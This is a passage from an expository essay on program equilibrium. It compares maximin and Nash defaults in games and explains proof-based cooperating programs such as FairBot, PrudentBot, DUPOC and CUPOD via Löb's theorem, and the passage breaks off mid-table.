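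Another argument for maximin is that if player 2 plays the equilibrium mixture, Top, Bottom and every mixture of them give player 1 the same payoff. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by mixing three to one in particular, and that proportion affects only player 2's incentives. Ismail reports that Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend but thought maximin seemed preferable. By 1985 Aumann was firmer, writing that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

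The reply is that a rational player who expects the other to follow Harsanyi's advice would deviate from it. If player 2 expects player 1 to play Top half the time, player 2 should play Left and get 3/2 instead of 3/4. If player 1 expects player 2 to play Right three quarters of the time, player 1 should play Bottom and get 3/4 instead of 1/2. Equilibrium strategies don't have this problem, since by definition neither player gains by switching alone.

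Maximin is a poor prediction of what two rational players will do here, but it is still fairly good advice on what to submit. When player 2's program reads the maximin default and plays Left, player 1 gets the guaranteed 1/2. Player 1 could have got 1 by playing Top, but hasn't lost anything that the equilibrium default would have secured. Player 2's reply does show that two constant maximin programs don't form a program equilibrium here, whereas two constant equilibrium programs do. Eilon (1973), in *Further thoughts on the minimax principle*, treats the maximin strategy and the equilibrium as two separate solutions and makes the choice depend on the players' objectives, which seems right for this case.

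### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Ismail has a more damaging objection to maximin. Add one action, called trick, for each player:

| | a | b | trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −ε, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 | −ε, 0 |
| **trick** | 0, −ε | 0, −ε | 0, 0 |

Here ε is a small positive number. The old equilibrium is still an equilibrium, with payoffs (3, 4), because switching to trick would give either player 0. But the security level has fallen from 3 to 0. Every mixture of a and b gets −ε if the opponent plays trick, so the maximin strategy is trick, and a program that uses it as a default never gets more than 0. Player 1 gives up 3 points to guard against an action that would lower the opponent's payoff from 4 to 0.

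The maximin mixture of the original game, half a and half b, gets 3 against a and 3 against b. It gets −ε against trick, but an opponent that plays trick gets 0, while its best reply, a, would have earned it 7. An opponent that wants the highest payoff for itself therefore plays a, and the program gets 3. Mixing in some trick lowers the opponent's payoff by more than twice as much as the program's. However, this mixture lacks the no-profit guarantee relative to (3, 4). An opponent that plays a nine times out of ten and trick otherwise holds the program to about 2.7 and still gets 6.3. As it plays trick less often, its gain approaches 7 − 4, a leak of 3. The equilibrium mixture has the guarantee, but an opponent can hold the program to 2 by playing b and still get 4, the most it can get against that mixture. A designer who expects opponents to maximize their own payoffs may therefore prefer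 half a and half b, which is neither an equilibrium strategy nor a maximin strategy of the enlarged game. Ismail's solution concept, maximin equilibrium, follows a similar idea. It evaluates a pair of strategies by its worst case, but counts only the deviations that benefit the player who makes them.

Maximin can also do better than its reputation. Seven (2026), in *Maximin vs Nash*, gives this symmetric game, in which both players choose among three actions:

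| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| **y** | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| **z** | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

In the game's only equilibrium, each player chooses x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each, and both get 5.75. The maximin strategy plays y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8, which guarantees 5.5. The equilibrium payoff is slightly higher but isn't guaranteed, because the equilibrium strategy gets only 2.5 against an opponent that always plays z, and that opponent loses nothing by doing so. Hargreaves Heap and Seven compare the payoffs players actually receive, and two maximin players get 6.125 each, compared with 5.75 for two equilibrium players.

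The maximin default does even better when its code is open. An opponent that reads the code finds that its best reply is y, which gives the opponent 7.625 and the program 6.5. The default narrowly fails the no-profit guarantee, because an opponent that plays y almost a quarter of the time and x otherwise can hold the program just below 5.75 and get nearly 6.125 itself, a leak of 0.375. To do this, the opponent must give up about 1.5 points that it could get by always playing y.

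Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that a pair of maximin strategies can give both players more than any equilibrium once one player has two actions and the other has three, and that small changes to the payoffs don't destroy this advantage. It can't happen when each player has only two actions. In their count of all symmetric games with three actions and strictly ranked outcomes, neither maximin nor equilibrium play does better overall, so a designer has to compare the two for the game at hand.

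### When maximin secures a Nash payoff

An unprofitable game makes the choice easier, so it is useful to know how common such games are. In *Competitive Safety Analysis*, Tennenholtz (2002) considered the question from the perspective of someone building a software agent. If a maximin strategy guarantees the same payoff as an equilibrium, it is a more robust protocol, because other agents may malfunction.

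His main theorem covers games with two actions per player in which neither player has a dominated action (one that another action always beats) and no two payoffs that matter are tied. If a player's maximin strategy is mixed, its guaranteed payoff equals what the player gets in a Nash equilibrium. Write player 1's payoffs as a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The maximin mixture makes the two columns equally good for player 1, and player 2's equilibrium mixture makes the two rows equally good for player 1. Solving either condition gives the same payoff:

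```
v1 = u1* = (ad − bc) / (a − b − c + d)
```

For the matching game above this is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0 − 0 + 1) = 1/2.

One of Tennenholtz's applications is a network with two lines. Two users each send a message, and if they choose the same line, each gets half its value. Suppose the fast line is worth 30 and the slow one 24. In the mixed equilibrium, each user takes the fast line two thirds of the time and expects 20. A user who plays the maximin strategy takes it four ninths of the time and expects 20 whatever the other user does. A user who plays the equilibrium mixture expects only 18 if the other user always takes the fast line, and the other user still expects 20 by doing so.

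By the theorem, the maximin payoff equals the payoff in one equilibrium, which may not be a good one. The network game has two other equilibria, in which the users take different lines and one gets 30 and the other 24. Both users then get more than the 20 that maximin guarantees. But to reach either equilibrium, they must agree on who gets the fast line.

The theorem also requires the maximin strategy to be mixed. Tennenholtz shows why with this game:

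| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| **Bottom** | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

Player 1's maximin strategy is Bottom, which guarantees 50. In the only equilibrium, player 1 plays Top and Bottom equally often and gets 52. Bottom is still the better default for a program whose opponent reads its code. Against Bottom, player 2 gets 200 from Left and 90 from Right, so its best reply is Left, and player 1 then gets 60. Player 2 can push player 1 below 52 only by playing Right more than 80% of the time, which leaves player 2 with less than 112, compared with 150 in equilibrium, so the strict no-profit guarantee holds. The equilibrium mixture has a floor of 45, and player 2 can hold player 1 to that floor without losing anything, since it gets 150 from either action.

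For larger games, Tennenholtz asks what fraction of a Nash payoff a player can secure. A strategy is C-competitive if, as the number of players grows, it guarantees at least 1/C of the lowest payoff the player could get in equilibrium. In one example, many users share two network lines, and the slow line is worth α times as much as the fast one, with α between 1/2 and 1. A user who takes the fast line with probability α/(1 + α) secures at least 8/9 of an equilibrium payoff. The other users do the most damage by splitting evenly between the lines, because if they crowd onto one, the other becomes more valuable. If the slow line can have any speed, a user can still secure at least 3/4 of an equilibrium payoff. When the slow line is worth less than a third of the fast one, the safe strategy is to always take the fast line.

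In Tennenholtz's model of a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the maximin and equilibrium strategies are the same, so the designer doesn't have to choose. But the guarantee is weaker, falling towards 1/e (about 37%) of the equilibrium payoff as the number of bidders grows. It also depends on nobody bidding more than the item is worth to them, so it doesn't cover a program built to do harm, which could outbid everyone.

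### What people do in unprofitable games

The debate over unprofitable games is partly about how people behave, which experiments can test. Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, had people play two such games with three actions per player. In both, maximin guarantees the Nash payoff but is not an equilibrium. The Nash strategy is riskier in one game than in the other, so the experiment could test whether players avoid it because of the risk. The results supported the critics' doubts about equilibrium play, but not their prediction that players would choose maximin instead. Neither Nash nor maximin play accounted for more than 53% of the choices in either game.

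One possible explanation is that people find it hard to randomize, so their single actions are a poor guide to their intended strategy. In *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, an experiment with two actions per player, subjects could choose the probabilities themselves, but their choices were still far from both the equilibrium and maximin mixtures. Quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, predicted their average choices well.

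These subjects chose their strategies themselves, whereas a designer has time to calculate and the program can read the opponent's code. But if designers are anything like these subjects, many opposing programs won't play an equilibrium strategy. A designer who submits the equilibrium default then can't count on u1\*, and the payoff floor matters more.

### When the game has several equilibria

Two designers can each calculate correctly and still choose strategies from different equilibria, as when both programs dare in Chicken. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a larger game with two equilibria, worth (4, 2) and (3, 5), in which each player can guarantee 2 by playing maximin. If the players choose strategies from different equilibria, both get 0. If each picks one of the two equilibrium strategies at random, each gets 1.75 on average, less than the maximin guarantee. Both equilibria give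 each player at least 2, so the loss comes entirely from mismatches.

Designers can avoid mismatches if they use the same rule for selecting an equilibrium. The table shows the outcomes in Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes when both designers use the same rule. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players get 2 and 1 if both choose a, 1 and 2 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise.

| Rule that both designers follow | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes |
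|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium that is best for one's own side | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Equilibrium that is worst for one's own side | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 2, 2 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| Equilibrium that is best for player 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 1 |
| No equilibrium: play a maximin strategy | 3, 3 | 2/3, 2/3 |

A rule that refers to "one's own side" gives the two designers different equilibria whenever their interests conflict, and whether this mismatch is harmless depends on the game. If both programs modestly choose the equilibrium the other side prefers, they both swerve in Chicken and avoid a crash, but in the Battle of the Sexes they go to different events.

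The symmetric rule avoids this by treating both players alike. Its theoretical basis is the general method that Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988 for selecting a single equilibrium in any game. In *The Minority of Three-Game*, Chmura, Güth and colleagues (2010) apply this method to a game in which three players each choose one of two alternatives and whoever chooses alone does best. The game has many equilibria in which the players end up with different payoffs, but the method selects the equilibrium in which each player tosses a fair coin.

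In the Battle of the Sexes, the symmetric equilibrium gives each player 2/3, which is less than the 1 that the less favoured player gets in either of the other equilibria. By Tennenholtz's result, a maximin default guarantees the same 2/3 without any agreement, while player 1's strategy from the symmetric equilibrium gets only 1/3 against an opponent that always chooses b. So a designer who would settle for the symmetric equilibrium in this game does better to submit the maximin strategy.

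Favouring player 1 gives both players more in the Battle of the Sexes, but someone has to decide who is player 1, and in Chicken the other player's designer would get 1 instead of 4. Any selection rule also works only if both designers adopt it and agree on the payoffs. Designers who can settle this in advance could agree on the outcome directly, and those who can't don't know whether the other side uses the same rule.

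Open code only partly solves the problem of mismatched defaults. A program can read which equilibrium its opponent defaults to and switch to the matching strategy, but this lets an opponent that never switches choose the equilibrium, as happened with the machine that copies its opponent in the Battle of the Sexes. Programs can also renegotiate after a mismatch, which raises questions about threats and fairness. If a designer has no such mechanism and no reliable convention, there is a strong case for a maximin default, because its payoff floor doesn't depend on which equilibrium other programs default to.

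### What a fixed default forgoes against weak opponents

A player with a fixed default plays the same way against careless opponents as against perfect ones. In matching pennies, the half-and-half mixture gets 0 against an opponent that shows heads every time, while always showing heads would win 1 per round. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, criticizes equilibrium strategies for not using what earlier rounds have revealed about the opponent. Player 1 could use that information by modeling the opponent and playing a best reply to the model, but this is risky because an opponent may show heads for ten rounds just to make player 1 rely on it.

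For repeated two-player zero-sum games, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, found a way to exploit weak opponents without giving up the value of the game. Player 1 keeps a running account of how much the opponent has already given away, and never risks more than that. Let k be the balance and σ1 the strategy for the current round:

```
start with k = 0
each round:  choose σ1 so that  v1 − floor(σ1) ≤ k
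afterwards:  k = k + u1(σ1, opponent's action) − v1
```

The left side of the inequality is the most that player 1 could fall short of the value v1 in this round. Since it can't exceed the balance, the balance never becomes negative. After n rounds, the payoffs entered in the account add up to n times v1 plus the balance, so player 1 averages at least v1 whatever the opponent does.

Suppose player 2 in matching pennies has a third option, dropping the coin, which forfeits 1 point to player 1. The value of the game is still 0, because player 2 never has to drop it.

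| Round | Balance before | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's action | Expected payoff | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | half heads, half tails | drops the coin | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | always heads | heads | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | always heads | tails | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | always heads | tails | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | half heads, half tails | tails | 0 | 0 |

In round 1 player 1 has nothing to risk and plays the equilibrium strategy. The dropped coin puts 1 point in the account, just enough to cover the worst result of always showing heads, and player 1 guesses that heads is now likely. The guess is right once and then wrong twice. By round 5 the account is empty and player 1 returns to the default, having earned 0 in total, which is the value of the game. If player 2 dropped the coin as bait, player 2 won back only the points given up. If player 2 had been careless and continued with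 heads, player 1 would have won a point every round.

The account must record expected payoffs, averaged over player 1's own coin flips. Suppose it recorded actual winnings instead. In ordinary matching pennies, player 1 wins the first round half the time by playing the equilibrium mixture. If player 1 then risked that point by playing heads, an opponent that anticipated this could show tails and win it back. When player 1 lost the first round, no gain would offset that loss, so player 1 would be down half a point on average over the two rounds.

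The method can't exploit every weakness. In ordinary matching pennies, the equilibrium mixture gets exactly 0 against every strategy, so the balance stays at 0 and player 1 can never safely exploit an opponent, even one that has shown heads a thousand times. Player 1 can safely take risks only after the opponent makes a mistake that loses points against the equilibrium strategy, such as dropping the coin.

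It also requires an exact equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, observe that the method has worked for small games, where such strategies are typically known in advance, but that successful poker programs for large games use simplified versions of the game and find only approximate equilibria. They extend safe exploitation to that case. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, argue that the traditional standard of safety is too strict when even a program that does not try to exploit its opponents is somewhat exploitable. They propose a different standard, adaptation safety. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps the expected payoff above the minimax payoff only with high probability, which gives it more freedom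 to act on what it learns.

Outside zero-sum games the account still protects v1, because it uses only player 1's payoffs. But it doesn't limit what the opponent earns, so it doesn't provide the no-profit guarantee. In the game with payoffs (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 0), the account would never allow a risk, because the maximin mixture gets exactly 1/2 against every opponent and the balance can't grow. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini let the designer set the risk directly. Their method takes a prediction of the opponent's play, a level of confidence in it, and a safety margin, and trades off the best reply to the prediction against the worst-case payoff.

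In a program game played only once, the program has no accumulated winnings and no earlier rounds to learn from, so any reason for leaving the default has to come from the opponent's code.

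## Leaving the default only on proof

A program that always plays σ1\* caps its opponent's payoff, but it can't earn more than the Nash payoff through cooperation. To cooperate, it has to leave the default against some opponents, and each exception could break the no-profit guarantee. The safest reason for an exception is a mathematical proof about the opponent's code.

### The construction and its guarantee

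The designer picks a target outcome, a pair of strategies τ = (τ1, τ2) that gives both players at least their Nash payoffs:

```
u1(τ1, τ2) ≥ u1*     and     u2(τ1, τ2) ≥ u2*
```

The program p then works as follows:

```
search for a proof that the opponent plays τ2 against p
if the search finds one:   play τ1
otherwise:                 play σ1*
```

The proof must concern the opponent's move against p, since an opponent can play τ2 against other programs and something worse against p. The proof system must also be sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

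If the search finds a proof, then by soundness the opponent plays τ2, so the outcome is τ and player 1 gets at least u1\*. If the search finds nothing, p plays σ1\*, and the opponent gets at most u2\* because σ2\* is a best reply to σ1\*. So no opponent can both push p below u1\* and get more than u2\*, and the leak is zero.

The argument doesn't require the search to be thorough. If the search misses a proof, p just plays its default, which loses some cooperation but is still safe. The argument also doesn't use the condition that τ gives player 2 at least u2\*, which is there to give the opponent a reason to cooperate. Player 2 gets u2(τ) if p finds a proof and at most u2\* if it doesn't, whatever program player 2 submits, so player 2 can't do better than reach the target. If both designers choose the same target and their programs reach it, the pair is a program equilibrium.

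The construction doesn't protect p from losses any better than its default does. If an opponent plays the action that hurts σ1\* most, and that action isn't τ2, p gets the same low payoff as a program that always plays σ1\*.

In Chicken, a designer can combine the half-and-half default, worth 2 to each player, with the target of both swerving, worth 3 to each. Two such programs get 3 each if their proof searches succeed. Against an opponent that always dares, the program still gets 0.5 and the opponent gets 2. The other two equilibria, worth (4, 1) and (1, 4), have no such target when used as defaults, because no other outcome gives both players at least as much.

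Designers may also choose different targets. Suppose both programs in the Battle of the Sexes default to the mixed equilibrium, but player 1's program targets both choosing a and player 2's targets both choosing b. Neither program plays the action the other's target requires, so both searches fail and each player gets the default payoff of 2/3. Mismatched targets therefore only prevent the players from improving on the default, whereas mismatched defaults can cause a crash. But the construction doesn't determine whose target to use. Barasz and colleagues observe that programs of this kind turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem.

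### FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the natural target is mutual cooperation and the default is defection. This gives the program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot:

```
if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers. It can describe programs because we can encode their text and computation steps as numbers. "This program returns C on this input" then becomes a statement about numbers.

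CooperateBot's code returns C whatever it reads, which is easy to prove, so FairBot cooperates and both get 3. PA can't prove that DefectBot cooperates, because that is false, so FairBot defects and both get 1. CliqueBot defects because FairBot's text differs from its own, so FairBot defects too and both get 1.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself that contain an extra space or are written in a different programming language. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different proof systems. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot searching for proofs in PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one using PA plus "PA is consistent".

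The version with the false axiom cooperates, but it isn't safe. An opponent can use this program:

```
if PA proves that 0 = 1:   cooperate
else:                      defect
```

The false axiom implies that PA proves everything, including 0 = 1, so this FairBot finds a "proof" that the opponent cooperates. PA in fact proves no such thing, and the opponent defects. FairBot gets 0 and the opponent gets 5, a leak of 4. The guarantee requires a sound proof system, and a designer who checks only for consistency would miss the problem, because adding the false axiom doesn't create a contradiction.

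### Why two FairBots cooperate

When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with this rule. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen in a version with a limited search, and around 95% predicted defection. A common reason was that one program would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end.

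Both cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □φ means "PA proves φ".

```
Löb's theorem:   if PA proves (□φ → φ), then PA proves φ
```

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then PA can prove the statement itself. So PA can prove "if it's provable, it's true" only about statements it can already prove, which is surprising because the claim seems harmless for any statement. For example, PA can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" unless it is inconsistent. Since that statement amounts to saying that PA is consistent, PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

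For FairBot, the implication comes from the program's code, because FairBot cooperates whenever it finds the right proof. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues argue as follows, and PA can prove every line:

```
1.  □A → B   and   □B → A            from the code of the two programs
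2.  □(A and B) → (□A and □B)         a proof of both gives a proof of each
3.  □(A and B) → (A and B)           from 1 and 2
4.  A and B                          from 3, by Löb's theorem
```

Since PA proves A and B, both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. The argument treats the two programs as separate, so it doesn't depend on their having the same code.

The proof of Löb's theorem also shows what happens to the endless chain of proofs about proofs. Let M be the statement that both programs cooperate, and let Ψ be the self-referential sentence "if Ψ is provable, then M". Logicians can construct such sentences with a trick like the one that lets Howard's program recognize its own text.

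```
1.  □Ψ → □(□Ψ → M)      because Ψ is the sentence (□Ψ → M)
2.  □Ψ → □□Ψ            PA can verify any proof it has
3.  □Ψ → □M             from 1 and 2
4.  □M → M              line 3 of the FairBot argument
5.  □Ψ → M              from 3 and 4
6.  Ψ                   because line 5 is Ψ
7.  □Ψ                  because lines 1 to 6 are a proof of Ψ
8.  M                   from 5 and 7
```

One self-referential sentence replaces the infinite chain. The argument leads to cooperation rather than defection because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect.

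### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, while DefectBot gets 5. Barasz and colleagues count this as a flaw in FairBot. They argue that many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without being anyone's partner. Their example is a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but won't. Nobody would infect their friends in exchange.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, has two conditions:

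```
if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot
   and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot:
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5. FairBot passes, but proving that it defects against DefectBot requires proving that its search finds nothing, which means that PA has no proof of the false statement "DefectBot cooperates". This is true only if PA is consistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot runs this test in PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

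| Program's payoff | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Like FairBot, PrudentBot has the no-profit guarantee because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise it plays the default. A designer can add more conditions for leaving the default without checking the guarantee again, because extra conditions only make the program leave it less often.

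Some test like the DefectBot test is necessary for a program of this type to provably cooperate with FairBot and still defect against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if such a program considers only the opponent's move against itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. If PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, so nothing provable about FairBot's move distinguishes it from CooperateBot's.

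No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program there is an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

### Other games and more complex defaults

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post, extends the construction to all finite games, with any number of players. Its programs can output mixed strategies, which they need because deterministic programs of this kind have no equilibrium in matching pennies. The programs can also prove inequalities about their opponents' action probabilities. All probabilities must be algebraic numbers, meaning solutions of polynomial equations with integer coefficients, so that PA can settle every comparison. If the game's payoffs are algebraic, at least one Nash equilibrium meets this restriction, and constant programs that play it form a program equilibrium.

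Theorem 6 of the post improves on such an equilibrium. It starts from any program equilibrium in which each designer submits a single program, and from an outcome that is better for the players. Each new program plays its part of the better outcome if it can prove that all the others play theirs, and otherwise does what the old program would have done. Löb's theorem ensures that the new programs find these proofs when they meet. A designer who submits anything else faces the old programs, and no change was profitable against those.

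If the old program always plays σ1\*, this is the construction described above. But the old program may search for proofs too, and then running it as the fallback can go wrong. This can happen in a three-action game from Critch and colleagues, where a player can cooperate (C), defect (D) or "encroach" (E). Encroaching pays more than defecting and does the other player more damage.

| | Player 2 plays C | Player 2 plays D | Player 2 plays E |
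|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays E** | 4, −2 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

E is the best reply to every move, so the Nash payoff is (0, 0). Suppose both designers start with a program that plays D if it can prove that the opponent plays D, and otherwise plays E. Two copies of this program both play D and get 1 each, for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate.

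Now each designer adds a more ambitious target for the program to try before D. Player 1's target is for both to play C, which gives each player 2. Player 2's target is for both to play C nine times in ten and D otherwise, which gives each player 1.9. Because the targets differ, neither program can find the proof it needs, and both fall back on the old program.

The designers now get 0 each instead of 1. Player 1's program now needs a proof that player 2's program plays D, and player 2's program plays D only if its search for the ambitious target fails. As with PrudentBot, PA can't prove that such a search fails. Player 2's program has the same problem, so both play E.

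The post solves this by evaluating the old program as if no proof of the ambitious target existed. Each program looks for a proof that the opponent plays D if there is no proof that the opponent plays its part of the ambitious target, rather than for an unconditional proof that the opponent plays D. Assuming that no such proof exists supplies the fact that PA can't prove, and the two programs get 1 each. The step is safe because a program uses the conditional only after its search for a proof of the ambitious target has failed, when the assumption is true.

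Both programs have to use the conditional form. The original program, which plays D only with an unconditional proof, still plays E against the improved version. Critch and colleagues list the open problem of designing a program that cooperates where it can and also reaches (D, D) with the original program.

Theorem 6 is also limited because it rules out improvement only when each designer submits a single program. Designers who choose at random among several programs can sometimes do better, which is why the post calls the theorem "not very satisfying".

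### Searches that stop

FairBot as defined above can't run on a real computer. Before it reached the word "else", it would have to check infinitely many possible proofs. Critch and colleagues therefore give their programs a limit k on the length of the proofs they check, in characters. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with such a limit, and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") is its mirror image:

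```
DUPOC(k):  if a proof of at most k characters shows that the opponent cooperates with me:
               cooperate
           else:
               defect

CUPOD(k):  if a proof of at most k characters shows that the opponent defects against me:
               defect
           else:
               cooperate
```

DUPOC has the no-profit guarantee for every k. If its search fails, it defects, which is the Nash equilibrium move, and the opponent gets at most 1. CUPOD instead cooperates when its search fails, so an opponent that defects gets 5.

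Critch and colleagues use DefectBot to show what can go wrong when the limit on proof length is too short. CUPOD(10) looks for a proof, of at most 10 characters, that DefectBot defects. DefectBot obviously does, but proving it takes more than 10 characters, so CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it would find the proof and defect.

Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem, because an opponent can always defect in a way that takes longer to prove. So CUPOD has a floor of 0 and a leak of 4 whatever the limit. Critch and colleagues prove that CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates, but that protects the opponent rather than CUPOD's designer.

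When an opponent's code is too hard to analyse, CUPOD cooperates, so its own designer loses if the opponent defects, whereas DUPOC defects, so an opponent that cooperates gets 0 while DUPOC gets 5. This gives designers who want to cooperate with DUPOC a reason to write readable code. But DUPOC's own designer loses when two programs would both have cooperated if they could have analysed each other, because each gets 1 instead of 3.

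When k is large, two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other and two copies of CUPOD defect, even though CUPOD seems friendlier. Both results follow from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let φ[k] be a statement about programs with limit k. Suppose the proof system can prove, for all k above some number, that if φ[k] has a proof of at most k characters, then φ[k] is true. Then for all large enough k, φ[k] has such a proof. For DUPOC, φ[k] is "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy", and for CUPOD it is "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy". The theorem doesn't establish how large k must be.

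Critch and colleagues also describe programs with a weaker condition for cooperating. CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent") needs to prove only that if it cooperates, the opponent does too. This is just as safe, because CIMCIC cooperates once it finds the proof, so the opponent must as well. CIMCIC cooperates with a copy of itself and with DUPOC.

Another variant handles randomness by looking for a proof that the opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it also cooperates with probability q. By the payoff formula for the Prisoner's Dilemma, it then gets at least 1 + 3q − q² on average, which is never less than 1, so this variant also has the no-profit guarantee.

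### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two meet with the same limit, but they couldn't prove it. Although the programs are mirror images, this doesn't guarantee that they take opposite actions. The proof checker they both use may not treat the letters C and D alike, and a proof about one action might be longer than the corresponding proof about the other.

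Duclaux and colleagues solved this by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. The system is PA plus two symbols for the actions and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates with it. If we swap the actions, DUPOC becomes CUPOD and CUPOD becomes DUPOC, and the statement becomes "DUPOC defects against CUPOD", which is what CUPOD is trying to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate even though CUPOD had proved that DUPOC defects. This can't happen in a sound proof system, so both searches fail and both programs play their defaults. DUPOC defects and gets 5, and CUPOD cooperates and gets 0.

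This holds for every k, so CUPOD always has at least one opponent whose defection it can't prove. The two programs use the same proof system and limit, and neither finds a proof, but one gets 5 and the other gets 0 because their defaults differ.

Arguments like these are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean 4, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over about two months. Because the kernel rejects any invalid step, a reader doesn't have to trust the agents, but does have to trust the kernel, an existing library of mathematical logic, and ten definitions that state what the programs and proofs are.

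More than half of the lines establish that the system can verify its own proofs with a limited increase in length. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version of this.

Critch and colleagues describe a program, DIMCID, that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They mistakenly state that it cooperates with CooperateBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when k is large, it defects against everyone. If DIMCID finds a proof of the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", it defects, and the statement is then true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. This holds whatever the opponent does, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

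Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings they studied among twelve programs. The other nine remain open and depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. Such a proof can't always fit within the search's own length limit. For example, a program might search for a proof that it defects against its own copy, cooperate if it finds one, and otherwise defect. The search must fail, because if it found a proof, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. The program therefore defects. If a proof of at most k characters could always show that a search with limit k had failed, that proof would also show that the program defects, and the search would have found it.

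This affects PrudentBot, which has to prove that opponents such as DUPOC defect against DefectBot, and therefore that their searches fail. Duclaux and colleagues give a version of PrudentBot with a limited search. It cooperates with DUPOC and with its own copy if proofs of failure fit within the limit, and defects against both otherwise. Nobody knows whether the proofs fit. The no-profit guarantee holds either way, but for now a designer who wants proven cooperation with copies should choose DUPOC.

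### What the search costs

The time needed to check every string of up to k characters grows exponentially with k. Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs would do, because running the searches would be impractical. Barasz and colleagues say not to expect such cooperation in practice yet, partly because the computations are long and partly because it requires a perfectly reliable exchange of code.

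Critch and colleagues reply that a program doesn't have to search in alphabetical order. If both programs check the known proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. The no-profit guarantee doesn't depend on the search order, so a designer can supply a list of likely proofs for the program to check first. But a proof written for one version of the opponent may not fit another, and the program then has to search. Critch and colleagues conjecture that, with a well-designed search, two copies of DUPOC could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem.

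Suppose analysing the opponent lowers FairBot's payoff by a small amount ε and PrudentBot's by 2ε, because PrudentBot has to reason about the opponent's own proof search. The best reply to FairBot is now CooperateBot, which gets the same 3 points without the deduction, so two FairBots no longer form a program equilibrium. The best reply to CooperateBot is DefectBot, and two DefectBots still form a program equilibrium.

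Cooperation can survive if designers choose their programs at random. With ε = 0.12, there is an equilibrium among these four programs in which each designer submits CooperateBot 6% of the time, FairBot 90% and PrudentBot 4%:

| Program submitted | Average payoff before costs | Cost | Average payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2.88 | 0 | 2.88 |
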